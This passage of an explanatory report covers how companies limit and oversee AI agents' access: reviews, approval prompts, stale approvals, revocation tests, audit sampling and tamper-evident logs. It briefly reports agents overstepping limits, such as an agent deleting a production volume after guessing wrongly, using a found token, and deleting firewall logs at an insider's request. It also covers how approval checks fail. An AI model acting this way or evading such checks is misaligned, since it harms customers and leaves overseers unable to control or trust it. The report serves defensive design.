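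**Periodic review of the rules.** A regular review is still useful for the rules for issuing access, including the templates, the lifetimes of grants, and the list of people who may create an agent from each template. Lumos' *Reviewing an Access Policy as a Policy Reviewer*, a help page for another access product, suggests good questions to ask: whether everyone the rule covers needs the access, whether the level is higher than the job requires, and whether people should have to request some of it case by case. It also sensibly advises leaving a written comment even when the rule is fine, so that the next reviewer can check whether the reason still holds.

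KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, recommends reviewing riskier permissions more often, keeping reviews smaller and giving them more context, and making temporary high-level access expire automatically. The engineer's company might review the coding template every month, because it includes permission to restart services, and a template for searching the staff handbook once a year.

A company under PCI DSS has to show that its review covers every account, because Requirement 7.2.5.1 applies to all access by service accounts. Approving 40 templates may not be enough unless the company can also prove that each agent matches one of them. The daily comparison provides that proof, but the company should ask its assessor before relying on it. Employees' accounts still need their six-monthly review, which could list the agents that use each person's access so that the manager knows the decision covers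 them too.

### Whether reviews were meant to stop misuse

Someone who runs access reviews could object that this criticism is unfair, because nobody designed a quarterly review to detect an agent's actions as they happen. In its discussion of control AC-6(7), STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* describes a periodic review as a check on whether the reason for granting a privilege is still valid. By that standard, the nine-second deletion at PocketOS is no more a failure of access reviews than of a yearly financial audit.

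The objection is right about speed, but reviews of agents also fail at their purpose, which is to check that there is a valid reason for access. The manager who keeps the engineer's role has not checked whether the agent has a valid reason to use it, and nobody checks the reasons for the 890 agents that are missing from the review lists. Reviewing templates and listing agents next to their users would correct both failures, but a faster alarm would not.

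Ordinary reviews still work well for access that changes slowly and has an owner who understands it. The hosting token is a good example now that the intermediary holds it. It never expires, only one program uses it, and a person who knows why it exists can decide in a minute whether the company still needs it. Reviews also work well for employees' roles, where correctly removing a permission prevents any later use of it by a person or an agent.

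Reviews can also uncover problems that no log would show. The company's experts especially valued the case of the two departed employees because it showed that system administrators weren't hearing about departures. Fixing that helps with every later departure, so it is more useful than removing four permissions.

### Risks of automating the reviewer

Using a model to check 24,000 lines is risky if it is trained on past decisions, as Groll's study shows. In the first version, the models almost always voted to keep access, because about 94% of the decisions they had learned from were approvals and many votes came from models with no relevant experience. A reviewer like this would repeat the habit of approving almost everything, which made automation seem necessary in the first place. The later version gave more weight to relevant experience, and it was useful because it only flagged approvals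 for people to recheck.

A model could instead recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. The experts Baumer and colleagues interviewed worried that reviewers would accept such suggestions without thinking, but the study suggests a milder effect. The researchers regrouped the students' decisions by whether the preselected answer happened to be right, and found that 17.8% of the remaining permissions were excessive when it was right and 23.8% when it was wrong. The students didn't follow the suggestions blindly, but they knew they were taking part in a study and had only 160 lines to review. They also had no reason to think the preselected answers came from an expert system, which people might trust more.

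A company that adds more AI reviewers still has to choose between approving access it should deny and denying access it should approve. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether AI guardrails respect authorization by changing only whether a requested operation was permitted. When the requirement was that no forbidden request get through, two models combined approved 586 of the permitted requests. Adding a third model reduced that to 502, a loss of about 14% of the valid approvals. The test covered single requests rather than entries in an access review, but a company that combines several cautious reviewers should expect to lose needed access in the same way.

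An AI reviewer can also be misled if it judges an agent partly by a description that the agent's builder wrote. The builder can make a broad permission sound necessary, and so could an agent that can edit its own description. The reviewer should rely on grants, logs and the task list that a person approved, and check descriptions against them.

It is safest to let software reduce access but have a person approve every extension. A program can disable an agent whose owner has left or remove a permission that nobody has used. This division also fits requirement 7.2.4, under which management has to acknowledge that people's access is still appropriate. Automatic removal still needs limits, because a program that wrongly removed 1% of the company's 24,000 grants would delete 240 in one morning. The program should work through a few templates at a time and stop when owners start asking for their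 access back.

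## Deciding which actions wait for a person

Expiry dates and template reviews limit which permissions the engineer's agent has, but they don't check whether each use is a good idea. The agent still has 10 permissions, 4 of which let it change domain names. A mistake with one of those 4 could take the company's website offline, even though every reviewer was right to keep the permission. The company may want a person to approve a few actions like this each time.

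### How an approval differs from a grant

Zhou and Zhang use "grant" for the part of a user's authority that an agent receives for a task. An "approval" is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of an extension to the grant. The person who makes a grant doesn't yet know what the agent will do, so the grant has to cover a range of actions. An approver decides during the task, after the agent has chosen a specific action, so she has better information but is probably busy with something else.

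The person approving an action can be away from her desk. South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID standard that lets an agent send a request to her phone and continue with other work until she answers. The request can include a short message explaining the action. If she never answers, the agent shouldn't take the action.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that coding tools such as Codex offer one-off approvals as well as approvals that last for a session or longer. A lasting approval, such as "always allow", grants a new permission, so the company should give it an end date like any other.

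Approvers also often see too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. If the engineer's agent wants to change a domain record, the request should show her:

- **Action:** change the server address in one domain record, with the old and new values.
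- **Target:** the company's shop, in production.
- **Credential:** the hosting token held by the intermediary, used on her behalf.
- **Consequence:** customers will reach a different server, and restoring the old address may take hours to work for everyone.

The target named in an approval request should come from the hosting provider's records, because the agent may be wrong about it. If PocketOS's agent had written such a request, it might have repeated its guess about staging.

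### A sorting rule

Three properties of an action matter most: whether someone can undo it, whom it affects besides the person who asked for the work (its reach), and whether it exceeds the original grant. The company can apply them in this order:

1. If the action is outside the grant, refuse it. A person can extend the grant, but as a separate decision.
2. If it is easy to undo and affects only the requester's own work, let it run.
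3. If it is easy to undo but affects other people, let it run only as part of a plan that the requester has approved.
4. If it is hard to undo, ask for approval each time. If it also affects customers, ask someone other than the requester.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who is affected | In the grant? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a staging log | It changes nothing | The engineer | Yes | Runs |
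| Change the staging configuration | Yes, if the old version still exists | Colleagues who are testing | Yes | Runs under an approved plan |
| Restart staging | The service returns in about a minute | Colleagues who are testing | Yes | Runs under an approved plan |
| Change a domain record | Only slowly | Customers | Yes, through the intermediary | Waits for a colleague |
| Use a token found on the disk | Depends on what the token opens | Possibly everyone | No | Refused |
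| Delete a volume | Only during an undo period | Customers, if it is in production | No | Refused |

The rule refuses actions outside the grant instead of asking an approver about them, because an approver can't judge the consequence of using a token that opens a whole account, like the one the agent found. The approver should find out what the agent needs and arrange narrower access. If a company does let agents delete production volumes, the last step of the rule requires a second person to agree. The engineers in the AWS incident didn't need a second person's approval.

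Reading a log is safe only if the agent can't send the contents to anyone else, because nobody can undo a disclosure. The table also oversimplifies by treating each permission as a single kind of action. Changing the configuration could mean adjusting how much detail the logs contain or pointing staging at the production database. The company should put the dangerous settings under a separate permission, or have a program check the new values.

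Similar criteria are already in use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in the company's coding agent that blocks actions such as irreversible deletions, changes to shared systems and searches for usable credentials. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who relies on this check for all his own code but reviews by hand anything that affects other teams.

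With 10 permissions, someone can sort them in a few minutes before the agent starts. A company with hundreds of tools might want a model to do it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model read tool descriptions and sort the tools by consequence, such as deleting or spending. In a simulation where a user had banned one category at a time, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. The model's sorting is therefore useful as a first draft that a person then corrects.

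### How many requests a person would get

Suppose 1% of an agent's calls need approval. At 20 calls a minute, one agent produces

$$20 \times 60 \times 0.01 = 12$$

requests an hour, or one every five minutes. Ten agents produce 120 an hour, one every 30 seconds. If a proper check takes one minute, those 120 requests need two hours of work every hour.

A person can keep up with approval requests by deciding faster. Participants in one of Yan's groups decided on all 18 actions of a simulated day, spending about 8 seconds on each. At that pace, 120 requests take 16 minutes. But these participants approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked the agent to do.

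The company can instead base the number of approvals on how much time the engineer has. If she can spend 10 minutes an hour on approvals and each takes 2 minutes, she can handle 5 requests an hour. Ten agents make 12,000 calls an hour, so only one call in 2,400, or about 0.04%, can wait for her approval.

### Whether people still read the requests

South gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it earns the most clicks. That instruction can trigger hundreds of calls within seconds, and a person asked to approve each one would soon do so by reflex. South calls this consent fatigue and concludes that rules set in advance have to replace approval of each action. South argues from examples and doesn't measure how people behave.

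Anthropic's post about building auto mode reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These figures are weaker evidence of careless approval than they seem, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

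The August post also reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If each agent makes 12 requests an hour, the engineer would reach her fiftieth prompt after about four hours with one agent and after 25 minutes with ten.

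The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the engineer does, but they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because the post promotes the automated check as an alternative to prompts. The rates may not carry over exactly to a company, but a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that even a large correction would leave most dangerous commands approved.

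Independent research also suggests that many people approve requests without reading them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), so training on the risks may not help much. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve risky actions without close review. This is only a correlation, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, but it is consistent with the case for showing approvers the old and new values.

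Fatigue can't fully explain why people approve actions they shouldn't. Yan's participants, 113 people from outside the software industry, saw at most 18 requests in about 11 minutes. In the group that decided on every action, 12 of 34 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, though nobody had asked it to. They may have thought the deletion was helpful or forgotten the task. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be stricter with their own files. Still, the result supports having software refuse actions outside the grant, since people often approve them when asked.

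Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful either. Another group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and the rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Part of this gap may exist because people who had banned a category were never asked about it. Even counting those automatic refusals, the group with standing rules blocked less overall.

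Surveys differ on how common human review is. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 50% required an additional human review of high-risk changes. In JumpCloud's survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US, a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. A JumpCloud executive cited these figures in an ITPro opinion piece, *AI agents are gaining employee-level access*. The size of the fall is uncertain because JumpCloud sells access management and it is unclear from the article whether the same organisations answered both times. The surveys also differ in that developers described their own practice, while IT leaders described their organisations'.

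### Alternatives to approving every action

Every control sometimes allows an action it should have stopped, or stops one it should have allowed. The consequences depend on the control:

| Control | If it wrongly allows an action | If it wrongly stops an action |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The action happens at once | The agent waits or gives up |
| Approval of a plan | Every action in the plan can happen | The agent needs a new plan |
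| Spending or call limit | Damage can continue up to the limit | The agent stops partway through the task |
| Undo period | The action becomes final if nobody notices in time | Someone has to repeat the action |
| Automated check | The action happens and probably nobody looks at it | The agent tries another way or asks a person |

**Approving a plan.** The engineer could approve the whole repair at the start, allowing the agent to read the logs, correct the configuration, build a new version and restart staging up to twice. People seem to read plans more closely than single requests, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of those users must have rejected plans because they wanted a different solution, but people are well placed to make that judgement too. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues intervened more often because an agent had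 misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

An agent often can't write a useful plan until it has looked around, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first. The engineer's agent could read logs and configuration freely, then present its plan before changing anything. The plan needs clear limits, because a vague plan such as "fix staging" would permit almost anything.

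**Limits on spending or calls.** South suggests credentials that work for only a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage an agent can do even if its access is revoked late. Such limits are predictable and take little effort to enforce because they don't require judging individual actions. But this also means that they allow harmful actions within the limit, so they can contain damage that accumulates but can't prevent a single deletion.

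**Delayed execution and undo periods.** A system can hold an action for a while before carrying it out, as some email programs do with outgoing messages, or carry it out and keep what is needed to reverse it. Holding works for payments and messages, while reversal works for deletions and configuration changes. In both cases the action stands unless a person cancels or reverses it, whereas an action that needs approval doesn't happen until a person approves it. The agent doesn't have to wait for an answer, and a person can review the day's actions in one sitting.

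The recovery period has to be longer than the longest stretch when nobody is checking. An office that closes from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning needs more than 63 hours, so Railway's 48 would be too short. The agent also mustn't have permission to shorten the period or empty the store of deleted items. A disclosure can't be undone, so the system has to hold messages before sending them, and that helps only if someone reads them before they go out.

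Anthropic's auto mode uses a language model to check whether the user authorised each risky action. Anthropic's first post on it reports that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by mistake and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as covered by something the user had said earlier. Explicit grants help because they leave less to interpretation.

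If the 0.4% rate held for ten agents making a combined 12,000 calls an hour, the check would wrongly block 48 calls an hour. Most of these wouldn't reach the engineer, because a blocked agent looks for a safer way to continue, and the program goes back to asking her only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is sensible if the reviewer gets two such requests a day and has time to read them, but it would achieve little if those requests were mixed in with 120 others every hour.

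The benefit of a check also depends on how people respond to the actions it flags. In another of Yan's groups, a model decided which actions needed a person's attention. It flagged all seven that went beyond the task, but the participants approved 46% of them.

A combination of controls would work best for the engineer's company. The grant excludes volume deletion, the engineer approves a plan for each repair, and an automated check covers commands whose effects are hard to predict. A colleague approves changes to domain records. An hour-long repair with one such change then needs two human decisions instead of 12.

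### When an approval goes stale

Suppose the agent asks at 10:00 for permission to restart staging, and the engineer is in a meeting until 11:00. At 10:30 a colleague starts a two-hour test on staging. The engineer approves the request after her meeting, and the restart ruins the test. The request was reasonable at 10:00 but out of date by the time she approved it.

*Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when someone checks it from whether it is still acceptable when the system carries it out. A single approval tends to merge these two questions. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) lists changes that can happen between the check and the action, such as another program altering network rules, replacing keys or shutting down the target machine.

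Shared budgets have the same problem. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent 9 credits when one request goes to a person for review. While it waits, another request goes through and uses up the budget. If the person then approved the first request and the system carried it out, spending would reach 11 credits, over the limit. The system therefore has to check the budget again after the person approves.

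A system can detect many such changes by binding the approval to the exact action:

1. The approval service writes down the action, the target and its current version, the new values, the credential, an expiry time and a serial number.
2. It shows these details to the engineer and computes a hash of them, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. She approves, and her device signs the hash.
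4. Just before the action, the service that will carry it out computes the hash again from the actual request and the target's current version. If the two hashes differ, it refuses.
5. It marks the serial number as used in the same step, so that a retry can't use the approval twice.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) notes that researchers and developers specified or built approvals of this kind several times in 2025 and 2026. One example is the custodian scheme in *SUDP* (2026). The intermediary that holds the company's hosting token could work the same way.

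The approval has to cover the state of the target as well as the request. The request to restart staging is the same at 10:00 and 11:00, so its hash would still match at 11:00, after the colleague's test had begun. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an approval to change a support ticket includes the ticket's number and version, so it doesn't work for another ticket or for the same one after an edit. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a change to the target, a value or the relevant state cancels the approval. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends that the service also check that nobody has revoked the agent's access since the approval.

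An approved plan can become outdated too. If the agent finds that the fault is in the database rather than the configuration, its new plan needs a new approval, even if the permissions stay the same. The service can enforce this by binding the approval to the plan's list of actions, targets and limits.

Binding an approval to too many details causes a different problem. Suppose something on staging changes every 20 minutes on average, at random times, and any change cancels the approval. If the engineer takes an hour to answer, the chance that her approval is still valid is

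$$e^{-60/20} \approx 5\%.$$

If she answers within five minutes, it is at least 78%. Every cancelled approval leads to another request, which adds to the load that made people stop reading them. Only changes that could alter the engineer's decision should therefore cancel the approval. For the restart, these might include a change in the running version or in whether anyone is testing, but not a colleague's edit to the documentation.

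## Checking that the limits hold and that every action can be traced

The company's records may list 10 permissions for the engineer's agent while the agent has far more, for example because the deployment service reads only the user's name in a token. An ordinary repair wouldn't reveal this, since it needs only 6 permissions. Someone has to test the limits deliberately to find such mistakes. When something goes wrong, investigators also need logs that show who or what acted, and on whose decision.

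### Two log entries for one deletion

Suppose one of the intermediary's 4 domain operations is deleting a record, and one afternoon the record for the company's old shop address disappears. If the agent used the engineer's login, the log entry could look like this:

```
time      14:32:07
user      engineer
action    domain-record:delete
target    old-shop, production
result    success
```

If the agent used a delegated token, and the company also logs tasks and approvals, the entry could contain much more:

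```
time      14:32:07
user      engineer
agent     coding-agent, run 7
task      domain-cleanup-418
grant     coding-template, version 12
token     id 90c2
approval  id 77, by colleague
action    domain-record:delete
target    old-shop, production
result    success
```

| Question | Entry under impersonation | Entry under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Which person's authority was behind the deletion? | The engineer's | The engineer's |
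| Which agent acted, if any? | Unknown | Run 7 of the coding agent |
| What was the task? | Unknown | Cleaning up domain records |
| Which credential did the agent use? | Unknown, as she may have several sessions | Token 90c2 |
| Who approved the deletion? | Unknown | A colleague, in approval 77 |

With only the first entry, neither the engineer nor the company can prove whether she deleted the record. The entry doesn't provide non-repudiation, which is evidence that ties an action to someone so firmly that they can't credibly deny it. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* argues that agents running under local user accounts undermine non-repudiation. It adds that credential sharing is a particular problem where non-repudiation is essential, as in financial transactions.

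With delegation, the token identifies the agent, but the company has to add the task, grant and approval itself to produce the second entry. The hosting provider's log shows the same hosting token for every request, whichever agent made it. If the provider supplies a request number, the intermediary can store it with each call to connect the two logs. Matching entries by time is less reliable because two agents can delete records in the same second.

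The entry should contain the token's identifier but never the token itself. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs. The engineer's agent has permission to read logs, so it could find these credentials and use them.

### Testing the agent's access

An assessor (someone inside or outside the company who checks its controls) can start with the 160 permissions the agent should have lost. A script attempts one call for each, from the agent's environment and with every credential it can reach there. Asking the agent to make the calls is a worse test, because the model might decline, and the assessor would then learn nothing about the server. The targets should be harmless, such as an empty volume created for the test.

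The assessor should then repeat each call with an account that does have the permission. If that call fails too, the request probably contained a mistake, and the earlier refusal doesn't show that the limit works. Testing the 10 permissions the agent should still have is also worthwhile, because people work around limits that block ordinary work.

Some systems check permissions only when an agent starts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical customer support agent that keeps relying on old authorization decisions. An attacker who takes over one of its components can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check. An assessor can look for this flaw by removing a permission while the agent is running and retrying a call that requires it.

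To test revocation, a script can send a harmless read request every 5 seconds while an administrator revokes the agent's access. If the administrator revokes access at 10:00:00, the last successful call is at 10:04:50 and the first refusal is at 10:04:55, the delay is between 290 and 295 seconds, during which the agent could have made about 98 calls. The script should keep running for a while after the first refusal, in case the agent can obtain a new token. Delays vary between services, so administrators should test each service, preferably several times, and plan for the longest delay.

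Queued actions need a separate test. The assessor can schedule a restart of staging for 15 minutes later, revoke the agent's access and see whether staging still restarts. Zhou and Zhang note that if a request timed out just before the revocation, the only way to find out whether it went through is to check with the service that received it.

The next test removes access from the user instead of the agent. The assessor creates a test user, lets an agent act for her, and then takes away one of her permissions. What should happen depends on whose permissions the agent uses:

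| Arrangement | The agent's access after the user loses the permission |
|---|---|
| User's session | Ends when the service applies the change to her |
| Delegation, with her role checked at every request | Ends at the same time |
| Delegation, with her role checked only when the server issues a token | Continues until the token expires |
| Agent's own identity or a shared account | Continues |

Continued access is sometimes correct. An overnight agent with its own identity and a named owner should keep working when another employee changes jobs. But if an agent is supposed to act only for the test user and can still read files that she can't, it is a confused deputy. If one employee built the agent for others, the assessor should repeat the test with the builder's access, because the agent may be using the builder's credentials for everyone.

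### How many actions to trace

The remaining test is to pick actions at random and trace each one back to a grant:

1. Choose an entry from the log of the service that carried out the action. An action missing from the agent's own log could never appear in a sample from that log.
2. Use the token's identifier to find the delegation behind it.
3. Check that the grant covered this action on this resource and was still valid at the time.
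4. If the action needed approval, find the approval and compare its details with the action.

The trace fails if any step does. Suppose the assessor traces 50 actions without a failure. If a share $p$ of all actions would fail, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

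So even if about 6% of the agent's actions had no valid trail, 1 sample in 20 would still look perfect. The true rate may well be zero, but 50 actions aren't enough to show that. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of actions gives a good approximation. The last column applies each rate to the 12,000 calls that ten agents make in an hour:

| Actions traced without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible failures per hour |
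|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 36 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 |

If one of the 50 traces fails, the highest rate rises to 9.1%. The assessor should then look for the cause instead of drawing new samples until one has no failures.

Tracing 50 actions at five minutes each takes about four hours, and tracing 3,000 takes 250 hours. A program can do most of the matching for every entry, leaving people to judge whether the grant made sense for the task. This works only if the log contains the identifiers, so the fuller entry also makes large checks practical.

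Random samples often miss rare problems. If one call in 1,000 is a deletion, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including one, so the assessor should trace deletions separately. Failures also tend to cluster. If a badly configured sub-agent makes 2% of all calls, none with a valid trail, a sample of 50 will miss it 36% of the time. Sampling a few actions from every kind of agent reduces this risk.

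### Why good behaviour doesn't show that the limits hold

Suppose the original agent, with 170 permissions, repairs staging a hundred times and never touches the hosting token. That is useful evidence of how the agent behaves in this task, but the token would have worked each time. A restricted agent with 10 permissions could have made the same calls, so the company can't tell from logs of successful repairs which of the two agents it has.

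Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that evaluations should examine both what an agent does and which unauthorized effects remain possible. A simplified version of their condition uses three sets. Let $P$ be the effects that the approved policy permits, $E$ the effects that the agent's credentials and the services' checks in fact allow, and $B$ the effects that occurred during a test. A clean test run shows that

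$$B \subseteq P,$$

while the limits hold only if

$$E \subseteq P.$$

In one example, a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice. The system records this policy correctly but issues a credential for sending any mail. The agent may follow the policy and send only the summary to Alice. But the same credential would have let it send other documents to Bob, and the mail service would have accepted the request as valid.

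Successful runs also rarely include the conditions in which limits fail, such as timeouts or two agents acting at once. If the engineer's plan allows two restarts of staging, the assessor can have three sub-agents request a restart at the same time and check that only two go through.

Zhou and Zhang propose benchmarks that introduce such conditions and count three outcomes separately: forbidden requests that a service blocked, forbidden requests that succeeded, and permitted plans that the system wrongly rejected. Separate counts would be more informative than one overall score, which can make an agent whose forbidden attempts all fail look as safe as one that attempts nothing forbidden. Their paper is a survey and doesn't build the benchmarks, so it offers no evidence of how well current products would do.

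The forbidden-call test measures part of $E$ directly. Another advantage is that a server's refusal doesn't depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluation methods only partly reproduce real conditions and that small changes in wording can affect their results.

But no list of calls covers everything in $E$. A tool can start forwarding data to another company after an update, even though its name and inputs stay the same. If the company can't inspect a tool's code, the assessor can run the tool on test data in a sandbox, record where it sends data, and repeat the test after each update. The assessor also still needs to test the agent's behaviour, because the agent can misuse its 10 legitimate permissions without any service refusing a call.

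### What logs leave out

Ten agents working day and night make 288,000 calls a day. At 8 seconds per log entry, a person would need 640 hours to read one day's log, so people will never read most entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' long chains of reasoning and large contexts add to the volume, and that much of this material is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight.

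Keeping less context saves space but can remove the explanation an investigator needs. With full context at 20 kilobytes per call, ten agents would produce almost 6 gigabytes a day, compared with 144 megabytes for short entries of 500 bytes. The company could keep a short entry for every call and add the full context for calls that change something. It should also keep the context of reads from sensitive sources for at least a few weeks, because a leak often starts with a read.

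Some context never reaches the log. If an agent starts a build and the build script sends a file to an outside address, the agent's log may show only that it started the build. Repeating the task may not help an investigator, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. The guidance therefore recommends using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

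A complete log entry can also be misleading. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and so gains the agent's broad access. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, but the log shows a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do. Recording the task would help here if a person or program compared the agent's actions with it, because approving a payment looks odd under a task such as "answer a supplier's email".

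Finally, an agent may be able to change the records of its own actions. The guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. When testing forbidden calls, an assessor can also try to edit a test log entry with the agent's credentials.

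The services that carry out the actions should write the log entries, since an agent that writes its own can leave things out. A hash chain can then make later changes visible. Each entry $e_n$ gets a code computed from the entry and the previous code:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n).$$

If someone changes entry 500, its code and every later code no longer match. Anyone who can write to the whole log could recompute all the codes to hide the change, so the company should copy the latest code to a separate system every minute or so. Someone could still change entries written since the last copy without being detected, and the chain can't reveal an action that no service logged.

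### What official guidance asks for

The six agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026. They are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US agencies CISA and NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Their recommendations on identity and records translate fairly easily into tests:

| Recommendation | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Refuse access to any agent missing from a central registry | Start an unregistered agent and have it request a token |
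| Decide on authorization again for every request | Remove a permission while the agent is running |
| Record the chain of grants, with expiry times, when agents delegate | Trace a sub-agent's action back to the user |
| Log changes to identities and privileges | Change a test agent's ceiling and look for the entry |
| Flag differences between what agents say they intend and what they do | Have a test agent announce a read and make a harmless change instead |

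The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They don't set a maximum delay for revocation or a sample size for audits, so each company has to choose its own. The engineer's company might require revocation to take effect within five minutes and every deletion to have a complete trail.

The guidance isn't binding. CISA (2026) describes its contents as recommendations, and the document's disclaimer says they are general and shouldn't be relied on in any particular situation. According to TechInformed, NSA calls the document a cybersecurity information sheet. A customer could make the guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

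The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most companies are likely to accept. But the same document also explains how to approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records. The staging repair would probably count as low-risk, but changing the shop's domain records would not.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems, opened its project in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. In it, the NCCoE asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's action back to a person's authorization. The NCCoE planned to start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

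The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The August blog post drew on those comments to criticise shared credentials, long-lived keys and too much reliance on human approval. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, a subject on which the project had planned to use NIST's existing draft. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and accepts feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.)

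*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's principles for such systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. "Tamper-evident" is a more realistic aim than the concept paper's "tamper-proof", since a hash chain can reveal a change but can't prevent one.

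None of this binds companies either. The concept paper is a draft for comment, the principles appeared in a blog post, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. NIST plans to demonstrate working systems and publish a practice guide with example implementations. Until then, a vendor that cites this project to advertise its agent product as "NIST compliant" is relying on its own reading of the principles, and buyers should still run the tests.
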